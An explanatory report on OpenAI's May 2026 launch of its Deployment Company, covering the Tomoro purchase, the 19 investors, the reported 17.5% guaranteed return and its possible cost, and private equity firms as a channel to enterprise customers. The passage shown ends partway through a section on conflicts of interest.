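# The OpenAI Deployment Company and the purchase of Tomoro

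## What OpenAI announced in May 2026

The OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo) places software engineers inside other organisations to build AI systems for them. OpenAI launched it on 11 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that it would own a majority of the new company and control it, that DeployCo would start with more than $4 billion of investment, and that 19 outside firms had joined as partners. OpenAI had also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy that helps large companies use AI. Kachwala and Vinn (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI creates new unit with $4 billion investment*, that Tomoro started in 2023 in alliance with OpenAI. Tomoro's roughly 150 engineers and deployment specialists were to join DeployCo, which had already begun to hire.

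TPG, an American private equity firm, leads the partners, followed by Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield. A private equity firm buys companies with money from funds it manages, tries to raise the companies' value, and then sells them. The companies its funds own, wholly or partly, are its portfolio companies. Other partners include the Spanish bank BBVA, Goldman Sachs, and the consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company (which is separate from Bain Capital). Capgemini is also a systems integrator, a company that customers pay to connect new software to their existing systems. All 19 partners put in money. Weil, the law firm that advised Brookfield, describes its client as investing alongside 18 others.

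The Tomoro purchase had not closed when DeployCo launched. The two sides had signed an agreement, but it still needed regulators' approval, and OpenAI expected to complete it "in the coming months". OpenAI's promise of 150 experienced people "from day one" therefore depended on a pending deal. Axios, in *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026), wrongly reported that DeployCo had already bought the firm.

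### Access to a model and a working system

OpenAI ordinarily sells businesses access to its models. In *1 million business customers* (2025), it defined a business customer as any organisation that paid for seats or for use of the models through its developer platform. Seats are accounts that let employees use a work version of ChatGPT. On the developer platform, the customer's own programmers write software that sends requests to a model and receives its answers. In both cases, the customer must decide what the model should do and fit it into the day's work.

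An insurer that wants help with incoming claims could buy a ChatGPT seat for a clerk, who could then paste in a claim and get a summary. A system that handles claims must fetch each one from the insurer's database, compare it with the policy, follow the rules on who may see medical records, send doubtful cases to a person, and put the result where the claims department will find it. Somebody also has to check, before and after launch, that the answers are right often enough to rely on. The model is one of many components, and most of the others differ from one insurer to the next.

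DeployCo sells that second kind of work. OpenAI calls the people who do it forward deployed engineers. They are software engineers who work inside a customer's organisation and build on the supplier's product. A typical job, as OpenAI describes it, starts with a short study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers and the engineers then choose a few workflows, and the engineers design, build, test and install systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. The goal is a production system, meaning software that people use in their daily work, rather than a trial or demonstration. An OpenAI job advertisement for a *Forward Deployed Engineer* in London makes the engineer responsible for everything from the first discovery work to the production rollout, and lists production adoption as one of the measures of success.

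Many companies had already tried to use AI without outside help. Axios noted in *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026) that private equity firms could simply buy OpenAI licences for the companies they own, but that many of those companies don't know how to use them. It also reported that some chief executives complain of time and money lost on failed AI experiments.

### OpenAI's reasons

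In its case for the new company, OpenAI wrote that more than one million businesses had adopted its products. It said it had learned from them that the next stage of enterprise AI would depend on how effectively businesses could deploy the technology. "Enterprise" here means companies and public bodies that buy AI for their own operations.

The one million figure dates from at least November 2025 and counts paying organisations. A design studio with three ChatGPT seats therefore counts the same as a bank with thousands, and the total does not measure what either gets for its money. It does show that OpenAI had little trouble selling access. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) put the number at more than two million, twice as many as a year before.

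OpenAI's managers said the trouble came after the sale. They described a "capability overhang", meaning that today's models can do far more than people use them for. In April, Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told her sales staff that the biggest bottleneck was whether companies could deploy the technology, according to the Financial Times article *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture*. She repeated the point publicly at the launch. ITPro's *OpenAI ramps up enterprise AI push with new consultancy launch* carried her statement that the challenge was to help companies fit AI into the infrastructure and workflows that run their businesses.

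Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the developer of the Claude models, took the same view. A week before DeployCo's launch, Nicholas Lin, Anthropic's head of product for financial services, described to Axios "a big gap" between what AI can do and the value the market gets from it (*OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*, 2026). He was discussing a similar venture of Anthropic's own. Both companies sell services meant to close this gap, so their agreement is only modest evidence for the view.

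OpenAI also had commercial reasons, which it left out of its announcement. Business customers brought in about 40% of its revenue in the spring of 2026, ITPro reported, and OpenAI expected the share to reach half by the end of the year. Anthropic had the stronger position in that market. Building systems into customers' daily operations also helps a supplier keep them. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group's AI unit argued in Reuters' *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026) that switching to a competitor becomes much harder once a company has a customised model integrated into its systems.

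Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that OpenAI also had an accounting motive. Engineers are expensive, and the cost of sending them to customers comes early. A separate company could absorb that cost, easing the pressure on OpenAI before it went public, and could report the services business separately. The separate reporting is the more plausible benefit. A parent company normally has to include the results of a business it controls in its consolidated accounts, so moving the engineers into DeployCo would bring in outside money to pay them without necessarily taking the expense off OpenAI's books.

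### From the first reports to the launch

Most of the plan was public well before OpenAI confirmed it. On 16 March 2026 Reuters published *OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026). Citing four people familiar with the matter, it reported advanced talks with TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield about a company that would distribute OpenAI's products to the firms' portfolio companies "and beyond". The investors would commit about $4 billion at a pre-money valuation (the company's estimated worth before the new investment) of about $10 billion. Bloomberg reported the same two figures that day in *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026).

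OpenAI declined to comment on the plans, but Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told Reuters in an emailed statement that OpenAI was "building a deployment arm" to work directly with enterprises and partners. She said details would follow once they were final, and did not mention investors or sums.

On 23 March Reuters reported that OpenAI was offering the private equity firms a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%. On 22 April the Financial Times reported that the venture was called DeployCo internally and had begun to hire. It put OpenAI's own commitment at up to $1.5 billion and described the 17.5% as an annual return over a five-year investment. Both reports relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the plans. Palyekar (2026) summarised the Financial Times story for Reuters the same day in *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5 billion*, and added that the agency could not immediately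 verify it.

Bloomberg reported, citing one person, that by 4 May OpenAI had secured more than $4 billion for the venture from 19 investors and would keep majority ownership and control. MT Newswires relayed the report in *OpenAI Forms $10 Billion AI Deployment Venture With Private Equity Backing* (2026), including that the investors' networks included more than 2,000 portfolio companies and clients. OpenAI made the official announcement a week later.

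OpenAI's announcement matched the early reporting on the four lead investors, the sum and the majority control. The Financial Times had written that DeployCo's clients would be primarily the private equity firms' own portfolio companies. OpenAI described a broader group, saying that its investment and consulting partners "sponsor" more than 2,000 businesses and that the consultancies and integrators among them work with many thousands more. OpenAI published nothing about the guaranteed return, so the 17.5% figure still comes only from unnamed sources, though three news organisations reported it.

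### A separate company under OpenAI's control

Reporters generally called DeployCo a joint venture, meaning a company that two or more independent owners set up and fund for a shared purpose. OpenAI did not use the term in its announcement and referred to a "committed partnership" instead. However, Cooley, the law firm that advised OpenAI on the deal, titled its notice *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro*.

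Axios compared the plan with Avanade, a joint venture that Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture formed in 2000 to install Microsoft's software in large companies. Accenture eventually took control of Avanade and Microsoft kept a minority stake, whereas OpenAI, the software supplier, controls DeployCo from the beginning. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI also holds super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, so its voting power can exceed its ownership stake.

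OpenAI described DeployCo as a "standalone business unit" that will operate as an "extension of OpenAI". It is standalone in how it runs. DeployCo has its own investors and money, and OpenAI wanted it to develop an operating model and pace suited to the work. This makes some sense, because a software company can sell the same product to a thousand customers at once, while a services company has to find, pay and schedule people for each job.

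The second phrase describes what customers get. DeployCo's engineers are to stay in close contact with OpenAI's research and product teams and with the engineers OpenAI already sends to customers. If they know what the next models are likely to do, they can design customers' systems to improve when those models arrive. Customers may deal with OpenAI, DeployCo or both, and OpenAI says its control of the new company will make this feel like one service. OpenAI also planned to lend DeployCo some of its own employees.

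A company that has not yet decided whose AI to use might want an adviser with no stake in the choice. DeployCo is too close to OpenAI to fill that role. The systems OpenAI describes in the announcement all connect OpenAI's models to the customer's business.

The partners' texts differ a little on how separate DeployCo is from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that the $4 billion would help buy firms that advance "our mission", which it described as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In Advent's version of *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company to help businesses build around intelligence*, the same sentence refers to a mission that OpenAI and DeployCo share, "broadly beneficial AI deployment". An investor that expects a return from DeployCo had reason to prefer Advent's wording, but the difference may just be an editing change.

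### What OpenAI did not disclose

WinBuzzer (2026) noted that OpenAI had not published prices, target industries or launch customers. Without prices, a prospective customer could not tell whether DeployCo would charge for its engineers' time, a finished system or the savings the system produced. The pricing method affects how much of the risk of failure the customer bears. For example, a customer who pays by the day pays more if a project runs late, but one who pays for results does not.

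The announcement names Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games developer Supercell, which were all customers of Tomoro. Their work with Tomoro is evidence of the incoming staff's experience, but OpenAI did not claim them as DeployCo's first clients.

The announcement also omitted the investors' terms. Axios reported on launch day that the backers had a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits. OpenAI did not give a valuation either. Axios put it at $10 billion before the new investment and about $14 billion after it. OpenAI did not say how large its majority stake was, and it named only 15 of the 19 partners.

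OpenAI also did not name a head of DeployCo. The Financial Times had reported in April that Brad Lightcap, who until shortly before had been OpenAI's chief operating officer, was then managing the venture. The price of Tomoro was also undisclosed, as Fiegerman (2026) noted for Bloomberg in *OpenAI to buy consulting firm for private equity joint venture*, so outsiders could not tell how much of the $4 billion would go toward acquiring Tomoro and its 150 people.

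## The $4 billion from 19 investors and the return OpenAI guaranteed

OpenAI sorted the 15 partners it named by role, and other sources add two more names.

| Role | Investors |
|---|---|
| Lead partner | TPG |
| Co-lead founding partners | Advent, Bain Capital, Brookfield |
| Founding partners | B Capital, BBVA, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus, WCAS |
| Consultancies and systems integrators | Bain & Company, Capgemini, McKinsey |
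| Founding partner in Advent's copy of the announcement only | Thrive |
| In press reports only | Dragoneer |

The copy of OpenAI's announcement on Advent's website lists Thrive as another founding partner. A week before the launch, Bloomberg also reported an investment by Dragoneer Investment Group, according to Private Equity Wire's *OpenAI launches $10bn AI deployment venture with PE partners* and Chowdhry's *OpenAI Reportedly Secures Over $4 Billion For New Joint Venture* (2026). If Thrive and Dragoneer both invested, two of the 19 are still unidentified. Both articles also name SoftBank Group as a backer, whereas OpenAI named SoftBank Corp., the group's Japanese telecoms company.

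Brookfield is the only one of these firms whose contribution is public. It agreed to invest $500 million, about an eighth of the total, with its listed company Brookfield Business Corporation leading the investment (Brookfield, 2026). TPG's chief executive, Jon Winkelried, told shareholders on an August earnings call that TPG had drawn on three of its investment strategies, but he did not say how much it invested (TPG, *Q2 2026 Earnings*, 2026).

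Winkelried said that TPG had committed more than $4 billion "together with OpenAI" and the other investment firms. Taken literally, this means the $4 billion includes OpenAI's own contribution. The Financial Times had reported that contribution as an addition to $4 billion from outside investors. The difference of about $500 million affects how much outside money OpenAI would have to guarantee.

### Valuation and ownership

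Axios reported a post-money valuation of $14 billion ($10 billion plus the new $4 billion). At that valuation, the outside investors would own 4/14 of DeployCo, or about 29%. The other 71% would belong to OpenAI and anyone else who already held shares, such as employees. These percentages are inferred from the valuation, but they fit OpenAI's statement that it owns a majority.

OpenAI's contribution was much smaller than $10 billion. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI would start with $500 million "of its equity" and could add $1 billion later. This appears to mean shares in OpenAI, because the newspaper added that DeployCo could use the OpenAI equity it held to buy technology and intellectual property. If so, OpenAI spent no cash on the first $500 million but gave DeployCo a small stake in its parent company.

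The remaining $9.5 billion of the pre-money valuation must reflect things that are harder to price, such as the OpenAI name, close ties to OpenAI's researchers and the customers that the partners might bring. DeployCo had barely begun to hire when the investors agreed on the valuation.

The guarantee also makes the valuation a poor measure of what DeployCo is worth. Investors get the guaranteed amount even if the company was never worth $10 billion, so they have less reason to argue about the price than buyers of ordinary shares, who lose money if they overpay. A buyer without the guarantee might have valued the same company at much less than $14 billion.

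OpenAI's reported super-voting shares would let it keep control if its stake shrank. It would not need them to win a vote with 71% of the company, but DeployCo may issue new shares to pay for acquisitions or reward staff, which would reduce OpenAI's percentage. If each of OpenAI's shares carried ten votes to everyone else's one, for example, it could outvote all other shareholders while owning only about a tenth of the company. The number of votes per share is not public.

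### What the press reported about the guarantee

The details of the guaranteed return come from press reports. Neither OpenAI nor Brookfield mentioned it in its announcement, and Winkelried left it out when he described the investment to TPG's shareholders.

On 23 March, Vinn and Hu of Reuters described the offer as preferred equity, shares whose holders get paid before ordinary shareholders. They called the 17.5% minimum return much higher than such shares usually pay, and reported that the investors' claims would rank ahead of the other partners'. The terms were still being negotiated, and the final contract may differ.

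The Financial Times reported the 17.5% as an annual return. A person with knowledge of the plans told the newspaper, "That is a floor", and expected the real return to be much higher.

Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants*, published the day after Anthropic announced its venture, described the guarantee differently. It reported that investors could leave after five years "with a 17.5% gain guaranteed by OpenAI". Its reporter had not learned the level of the cap on their profits. Investors could get the much higher return that the Financial Times' source hoped for only if the cap is well above the guaranteed return.

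Outsiders know so little partly because of DeployCo's legal form. It is a limited liability company registered in Delaware, where the owners of such companies can divide profits largely as they choose and do not have to publish their agreement.

Axios's wording leaves open whether investors get 17.5% every year or 17.5% once, after five years. No published document settles this. Palyekar and Quartz took the annual figure from the Financial Times, so they are not independent evidence for it.

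The annual reading is still much more likely. A single gain of 17.5% over five years is about 3.3% a year, which Vinn and Hu's sources would hardly have called generous for preferred shares. The Financial Times also compared the guaranteed return with the minimum a private equity fund might aim for, and few such funds could attract money by aiming for 3.3%.

### What the guarantee could cost OpenAI

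Suppose the investors put in $4 billion and earn 17.5% a year, with each year's gain added to the sum that earns the next year's. After five years they would be entitled to:

$4 billion × 1.175⁵ = $8.96 billion

If the investors own 4/14 of DeployCo, the company's value would have to more than double, from $14 billion to about $31.4 billion, for their stake to be worth $8.96 billion. If DeployCo were still worth $14 billion after five years, their stake would be worth $4 billion and the shortfall would be $4.96 billion.

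The result depends heavily on whether the 17.5% annual return compounds. The Financial Times did not say, so the table includes a version without compounding, in which investors earn 17.5% of their original $4 billion each year, paid at the end.

| Meaning of the guarantee | Guaranteed total after five years | DeployCo value at which the investors' stake covers it | Shortfall if DeployCo is worth $14 billion |
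|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% a year, compounded | $8.96 billion | $31.4 billion | $4.96 billion |
| 17.5% a year, not compounded | $7.5 billion | $26.3 billion | $3.5 billion |
| A single gain of 17.5% | $4.7 billion | $16.5 billion | $0.7 billion |

All three rows assume that DeployCo pays the investors nothing before the five years are up. Earlier payments would make the final target easier to reach. For instance, if DeployCo paid out $700 million every year, the investors would already have their 17.5% annual return. They would then need only their original $4 billion back at the end, which DeployCo would cover if it were worth $14 billion.

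The calculation also leaves out dilution, the fall in the investors' percentage when DeployCo issues new shares to others. The smaller their percentage, the more the company has to be worth for their stake to reach $8.96 billion. If their share fell from 29% to 25%, for example, the required value would rise from $31.4 billion to $35.8 billion.

The guarantee may not cover the whole $4 billion. The Financial Times described it as a promise to the private equity backers, while Axios referred to investors in general. BBVA and the three consultancies may have invested on other terms. If the guarantee covered only $3 billion, every shortfall in the table would be a quarter smaller.

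It is also unclear how OpenAI would make up a shortfall. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* assumed OpenAI would absorb it, which could mean paying cash. But if the investors hold preferred shares with a first claim on DeployCo, they could take their $8.96 billion out of its value. In the $14 billion case, that would leave $5.04 billion for OpenAI and any other owners, instead of the $10 billion their shares were worth on paper. OpenAI would bear most or all of the loss either way, but it would need to find money elsewhere only if DeployCo were worth less than $8.96 billion.

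The Next Web estimated OpenAI's exposure at up to $700 million a year, or 17.5% of $4 billion. This is correct for the first year but understates the risk over five years. If the return compounds, it adds about $1.33 billion in the fifth year. The estimate also omits the original investment. If DeployCo failed completely and OpenAI had guaranteed both the investment and the compounded return, OpenAI would owe the investors $8.96 billion after five years.

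### Between a loan and ordinary shares

A five-year loan of $4 billion at 17.5%, with all the interest due at the end, would also grow to $8.96 billion. Like such a loan, the guarantee has a known minimum payment and a date on which investors can leave. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet* (2026) compared the deal to something a credit fund would buy, and suggested that accounting and securities regulators might eventually ask whether it is debt.

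But unlike a lender, who gets only the agreed interest, DeployCo's investors can earn more than the 17.5% floor, up to the cap, if the company grows fast enough. The Next Web's description of the investment as "fixed-yield" is wrong unless the cap equals the floor.

With ordinary shares, the investors' return would have no floor or cap. If DeployCo were worth $5 billion after five years, 29% of its ordinary shares would be worth $1.4 billion, and nobody would owe the holders anything more. If it were worth $100 billion, the same shares would be worth $28.6 billion. The DeployCo investors have given up some of that possible gain in return for protection against a low valuation.

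The Next Web argued that if DeployCo succeeded spectacularly, the financial backers would get more than they would have under a traditional structure. That is unlikely if the alternative was ordinary shares, because the cap would limit the investors' profits and OpenAI, as the main owner, would keep most of the profit above the cap.

Combining the guarantee with a cap also weakens the investors' incentive to make DeployCo succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the cap is three times the original investment, or $12 billion. The investors' stake would reach that amount when DeployCo was worth $42 billion. They would gain from growth only while the company's value was between $31.4 billion and $42 billion. Below that range, new business would make the guaranteed payment safer but no larger. Above it, the extra value would go to OpenAI and any other owners whose profits aren't capped.

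An investor with a guaranteed return gets it whether or not its portfolio companies hire DeployCo, which weakens the theory that OpenAI gave investors a financial reason to bring those companies in as customers. A private equity firm may still want its companies to hire DeployCo, because it profits when they become more valuable, but it already had that reason as their owner.

### Why OpenAI might have agreed

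In *More Magic Math from OpenAI?* (om.co, 2026), the technology writer Om Malik thought OpenAI needed money and that private equity was the last large pool it could tap. That explanation is hard to believe. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had raised $110 billion in February. Since it could sell that much stock, it did not need to promise 17.5% a year to get another $4 billion from DeployCo's investors.

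Malik's other suggestion was that OpenAI couldn't afford the engineers it needed in order to sell to big companies, and was passing their cost to the private equity firms. This is more plausible, but if the guarantee works as reported, the investors pay for the engineers now, and OpenAI has to cover any shortfall in their investment and guaranteed return if the business doesn't grow enough.

The delay could still help OpenAI. Investors who came in when DeployCo launched could leave in 2031, and *An Eye on OpenAI*, a research note from the data company PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026), reports that OpenAI did not expect positive cash flow until 2030. The Financial Times source also described the long commitment as a benefit to OpenAI, which would get "patient capital, locked up for five years".

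OpenAI may also have expected the guarantee to cost nothing. A person familiar with its financial plans told Vinn and Hu that OpenAI expected the venture to become profitable. DeployCo would charge for installing systems, take a share of the revenue from products it developed and deployed, and co-own new products. If OpenAI's managers believed this would make DeployCo worth well over $31.4 billion, they could guarantee a minimum return without expecting to have to pay for it, and keep the gains above the cap.

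Another possible explanation is that OpenAI offered the guarantee to get investors to accept a $10 billion valuation for a company that had hardly started. Anthropic was courting the same kind of firms without guaranteeing a return, but Axios valued Anthropic's venture at only the $1.5 billion invested in it. DeployCo's investors paid far more for OpenAI's name and prospects, and could reasonably ask for protection in case these turned out to be worth less. This explanation fits the known terms better than Malik's first one, though nobody involved has confirmed it.

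### Why some investors accepted and others refused

A guaranteed 17.5% a year is attractive to a private equity firm because it would normally have to take considerable risk to earn that much. Vinn and Hu reported that OpenAI was also offering early access to its newest models. According to Axios, the firms also had a defensive motive, since they knew they lacked expertise in AI and wanted ready access to it for the companies they owned or might buy.

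At least two private equity firms turned down both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Vinn and Hu. One was Thoma Bravo, among the largest buyers of software companies. Its managing partner, Orlando Bravo, questioned the ventures' long-term profitability and said many of the firm's companies were already using AI. Others said a large private equity firm could deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic without investing anything. They thought some firms were joining because their own investors wanted to see a clearer AI strategy.

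Bravo's concern about long-term profits makes sense even with a guarantee. The guarantee sets a minimum return, but the deal also caps investors' profits and locks up their money for five years. Firms that declined to invest also remained free to use any supplier's models.

The sceptics told Vinn and Hu that any large benefit would probably depend on board seats, equity stakes or other terms open only to lead partners. There is some evidence that the lead partners got more than the public list shows. Ropes & Gray, the law firm that advised Advent and Bain on their investments, also represented those two and Brookfield as a group on separate "commercial agreements", but did not say what they cover. In March, Vinn and Hu reported that many of the other firms in talks with the two AI companies were likely to take smaller stakes without board seats.

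The guarantee also depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. It would work as intended if DeployCo failed because it hired badly or ran its projects poorly while OpenAI prospered. But DeployCo could also fail because customers came to prefer another company's models, which would weaken OpenAI just when the investors needed its money. TPG is especially exposed to this risk because it also owns a direct stake in OpenAI, though it owns one in Anthropic too, which might gain from OpenAI's trouble.

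### Goldman Sachs and the rule against backing both ventures

Axios reported that DeployCo shareholders could not invest in Anthropic's venture, and vice versa. Neither company has published such a rule. The known investors mostly fit it, as Goldman Sachs is the only known DeployCo investor that Axios also listed as a backer of Anthropic's venture.

The restriction would prevent a firm from holding stakes in both ventures, which could let it learn the plans of each and choose between them whenever one of its portfolio companies needed help. But if Axios described the rule correctly, it applies only to the two services companies. It did not stop TPG from leading DeployCo while holding shares in Anthropic.

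Axios at first wrote that Goldman "may be in both". On the day of DeployCo's launch, it reported that the bank was the only investor to back both ventures. It suggested, half-jokingly, that this was because OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted Goldman to help manage their initial public offerings. That would put the bank in a good position to ask for an exception.

Later events support the part of this explanation about OpenAI. Rolfes wrote in June that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were leading preparations for OpenAI's share sale. However, Morgan Stanley is not among DeployCo's known investors, so a bank apparently did not need a stake in the venture to get the work.

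## Private equity owners as a route to customers

Selling software to large companies is slow because a salesperson has to find the right manager, show that the product is useful, get through a security review and negotiate a contract, then start again at the next company. A private equity firm can speed up the first steps at every company it controls. Besides money, this is the main thing TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield can offer OpenAI.

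### How an owner brings in a supplier

A private equity firm that owns most of a company's shares can normally appoint most of its board. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the budget, so the owner seldom has to give orders. The chief executive will probably agree to meet DeployCo's engineers if the owner suggests it.

Large firms also employ people to help run the companies they own. In its copy of OpenAI's announcement, Advent mentions a Portfolio Support Group and "operating partners", industry experts who advise its companies. A team like that can try a supplier at one company, negotiate a price for the others and tell their chief executives how the first project went.

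Some owners push their companies harder to use AI. Vista, a private equity firm that specialises in software, makes each of its more than 85 companies submit goals for generative AI every year and quantify the benefits, according to Bain & Company's *Global Private Equity Report*. But Vista's rule is about results, so a company could meet it with OpenAI's models, Anthropic's or its own.

Access to senior people may be what OpenAI needs most. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told The Wall Street Journal in July that AI developers were technically strong but lacked direct access to boards and top executives. OpenAI replied that it often discusses AI strategy with boards. Both comments appear in 赵颖 (Zhao Ying)'s Chinese summary of the story, *全力推动企业部署AI*. That same month, OpenAI hired Alisha Lehr from Morgan Stanley. Investment banks advise private equity firms on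 buying and selling companies, so Lehr may bring OpenAI more contacts at those firms.

### Where the owner's power ends

Directors have a legal duty to the company whose board they sit on, so a director appointed by TPG can recommend DeployCo but shouldn't vote for it if another supplier would do the same job for less.

An owner with a minority stake has much less influence. If it holds 20% of the shares and one of seven board seats, it can make an introduction and argue its case, but the other directors can outvote it.

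Existing contracts are also an obstacle. A company that has just signed a three-year agreement with another AI supplier would have to pay for both suppliers or pay to end the agreement early. A company's customers may also restrict by contract who can handle their data, which matters if the company processes medical or payroll records.

Boston Consulting Group (2025) warned that private equity firms keep a company for only about five years and may sell it before spending on AI pays off. It added that quarterly earnings targets conflict with the spending that large AI projects need. An owner that plans to sell next year has little reason to start an eighteen-month project unless it expects the buyer to pay for future gains.

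### What the figure of 2,000 businesses includes

OpenAI's figure of more than 2,000 businesses probably includes many that the private equity firms don't control. OpenAI wrote that its "investment and consulting partners" sponsor these businesses. In private equity, a company's sponsor is the firm that led its purchase, but consultancies such as McKinsey mostly advise companies without owning them. OpenAI did not explain what it means for a consultancy to sponsor a business.

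In April, Capacity's *OpenAI's $1.5bn DeployCo bet signals a new enterprise AI distribution model* (2026) put the number of businesses managed by the main private equity backers at more than 1,200. The other 800 or so could belong to later investors, such as Warburg Pincus, or be clients of the consultancies. Some are probably minority holdings, because investors such as Emergence Capital and B Capital are venture capital firms, which usually buy small stakes in young companies.

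DeployCo has too few engineers to serve 2,000 businesses soon. Zhao reported that OpenAI's teams usually have one to five engineers and that their projects last from months to years. With three people on each job, Tomoro's 150 staff could work for 50 companies at once, or 2.5% of the 2,000. TPG's president, Todd Sisitsky, told shareholders on the firm's August earnings call that there was a "tremendous disconnect" between the supply of such engineers and demand. The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that private equity firms and AI developers were still working out how to hire enough engineers for their ventures. For now, more engineers would probably help DeployCo more than further introductions to customers.

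### How a small saving can raise a company's price

Private equity firms make much of their profit when they sell a company, and buyers often set the price as a multiple of its annual earnings, usually before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. A hypothetical company that earns $50 million a year would sell for $600 million at 12 times earnings. If AI saved it $3 million a year, its earnings would rise to $53 million and its price would rise by $36 million, to $636 million.

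Debt makes the effect larger for the owner. If the hypothetical company owes $300 million, the owner's shares are worth the other $300 million. The extra $36 million raises the value of those shares by 12%, while the price of the whole company rises by 6%.

This assumes that the saving will last and that the buyer believes it will. It also leaves out the cost of building and running the new system. If the system cost $1 million a year to run, the net saving would be $2 million and the gain would be $24 million. Paying engineers $10 million to build it would reduce the gain to $14 million.

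A lower multiple could cancel the gain. If buyers saw AI as a threat to the company and offered only 11 times earnings, the company would sell for $583 million even after the saving, $17 million less than its original value.

### Profit from consulting and protection for software companies

Axios reported that private equity firms saw the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic as both offensive and defensive. The offensive motive was the chance to own "AI-native versions of McKinsey & Co.", consultancies built around AI from the start, which could produce very large returns. TPG partner Peter McGoohan told The Wall Street Journal that the market for AI services would eventually be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He has an interest in that forecast, though the cap on investors' profits limits how much TPG could earn from DeployCo if he is right.

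These firms also want to protect the companies they already own. Axios wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "decimating" the value of private equity portfolios, especially the hundreds of billions of dollars invested in software. A software company that charges per user, for example, could lose revenue if its customers need fewer employees or can build a replacement with AI. DeployCo's engineers could help such a company change its product before its customers leave.

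TPG has reported less damage than "decimating" implies. In the first quarter it lowered the multiples it used to value its private equity holdings, in line with falling public markets, according to MarketBeat. By August, Sisitsky said that 75% of TPG Capital's software investments were in businesses extremely well placed for AI. In the fund with the most exposure, about 5% of the portfolio was in companies TPG considered challenged by AI. TPG is judging its own investments, and it has reason to reassure shareholders.

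TPG's sales figures are a little less reassuring. Bookings at its software companies, meaning the value of newly signed contracts, grew by more than 20% from a year earlier in the first quarter, but only by a mid-teens percentage over the first half. Growth in the second quarter must have been much slower, perhaps around 10%. Bookings vary from quarter to quarter, so AI may not have caused the slowdown.

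Bain Capital's Max de Groen described a similar concern about which companies to buy, saying that the "transformational nature of AI has put an increased focus on quality" in technology investments (Canton, 2026, *Bain's Max de Groen*).

TPG also expects DeployCo to help it choose companies to buy. Sisitsky said that lessons from TPG's AI investments affected its forecasts for businesses it might buy, and called this a competitive edge. The edge would shrink if other bidders learned the same things. If every bidder for the hypothetical company expected AI to save $3 million a year, they could bid the price up by as much as $36 million, and the seller would get the gain.

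### The first portfolio companies

On 21 August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that private equity firms had begun placing AI specialists in companies they owned. PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026) summarised the story, whose main examples came from Ode, the rival services company that Anthropic formed with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman.

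At Chamberlain Group, a maker of garage-door openers that Blackstone owns, engineers work in groups of three on a "digital doorman" that recognises familiar faces and reports deliveries. Chamberlain expects $500 million of annual revenue from this business by 2030, up from at most $160 million in its earlier forecast, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*. The sales forecast doesn't show how much profit the engineers will add, but it does show why an owner might want them for more than cutting costs.

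The clearest example of this route is Conservice, a TPG Capital company that manages utility services. TPG's chief executive, Jon Winkelried, told shareholders on 4 August that DeployCo had started work there. The project is meant to automate bill intake, deal with bills that need special handling, and use machine learning to improve quality control. Winkelried said it would speed up growth and increase efficiency, but gave no figures for the cost or the savings.

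Brookfield also expects to use DeployCo across its operating companies, though it named none in its announcement. Anuj Ranjan, who runs its private equity business, said the companies had already seen "tremendous productivity gains" from AI, so they were evidently using it before DeployCo existed.

### Whether portfolio companies are a captive market

The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) claimed that the private equity firms had agreed to make their companies available as a "captive enterprise customer base". But David Trujillo, a TPG partner, told Bloomberg Television that the arrangement was non-exclusive and that TPG's companies could work with other AI providers, according to Private Equity Wire's *TPG frames OpenAI partnership as standard operating model for PE firm*.

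Trujillo compared the deal with TPG's existing partnerships with companies such as Intel and AT&T. He also said that many executives at TPG's companies were still testing AI tools and comparing costs. An owner that forced them all to use one supplier at this stage would lose the chance to find out which one worked best.

TPG's other AI projects support his account. Boomi, a TPG company that sells software that connects other programs, has developed an AI product that builds these connections from a plain English description. Jack Weingart, TPG's outgoing chief financial officer, said it had helped Boomi reach more than $100 million of recurring revenue that TPG calls "AI-activated". Winkelried described TPG's own AI staff as a source of value "beyond DeployCo".

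DeployCo did not limit itself to its investors' companies. At the end of July it was still choosing its first customers, and its stated priority was companies that had worked with OpenAI for a long time, as Zhao reported. Some of these may also belong to the investors.

TPG can get DeployCo an early meeting with its portfolio companies, recommend it to them and help with the changes a project requires. Judging by Conservice, this support can lead to work, but the other companies can still refuse, so "captive" is too strong a word. The Next Web itself noted that large software projects in private equity portfolios had a mixed record.

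### When the owner profits from the supplier

A private equity firm that owns part of DeployCo has a conflict of interest when it recommends DeployCo to other companies it owns. How much this matters depends on the size of the firm's stakes in DeployCo and in those companies.

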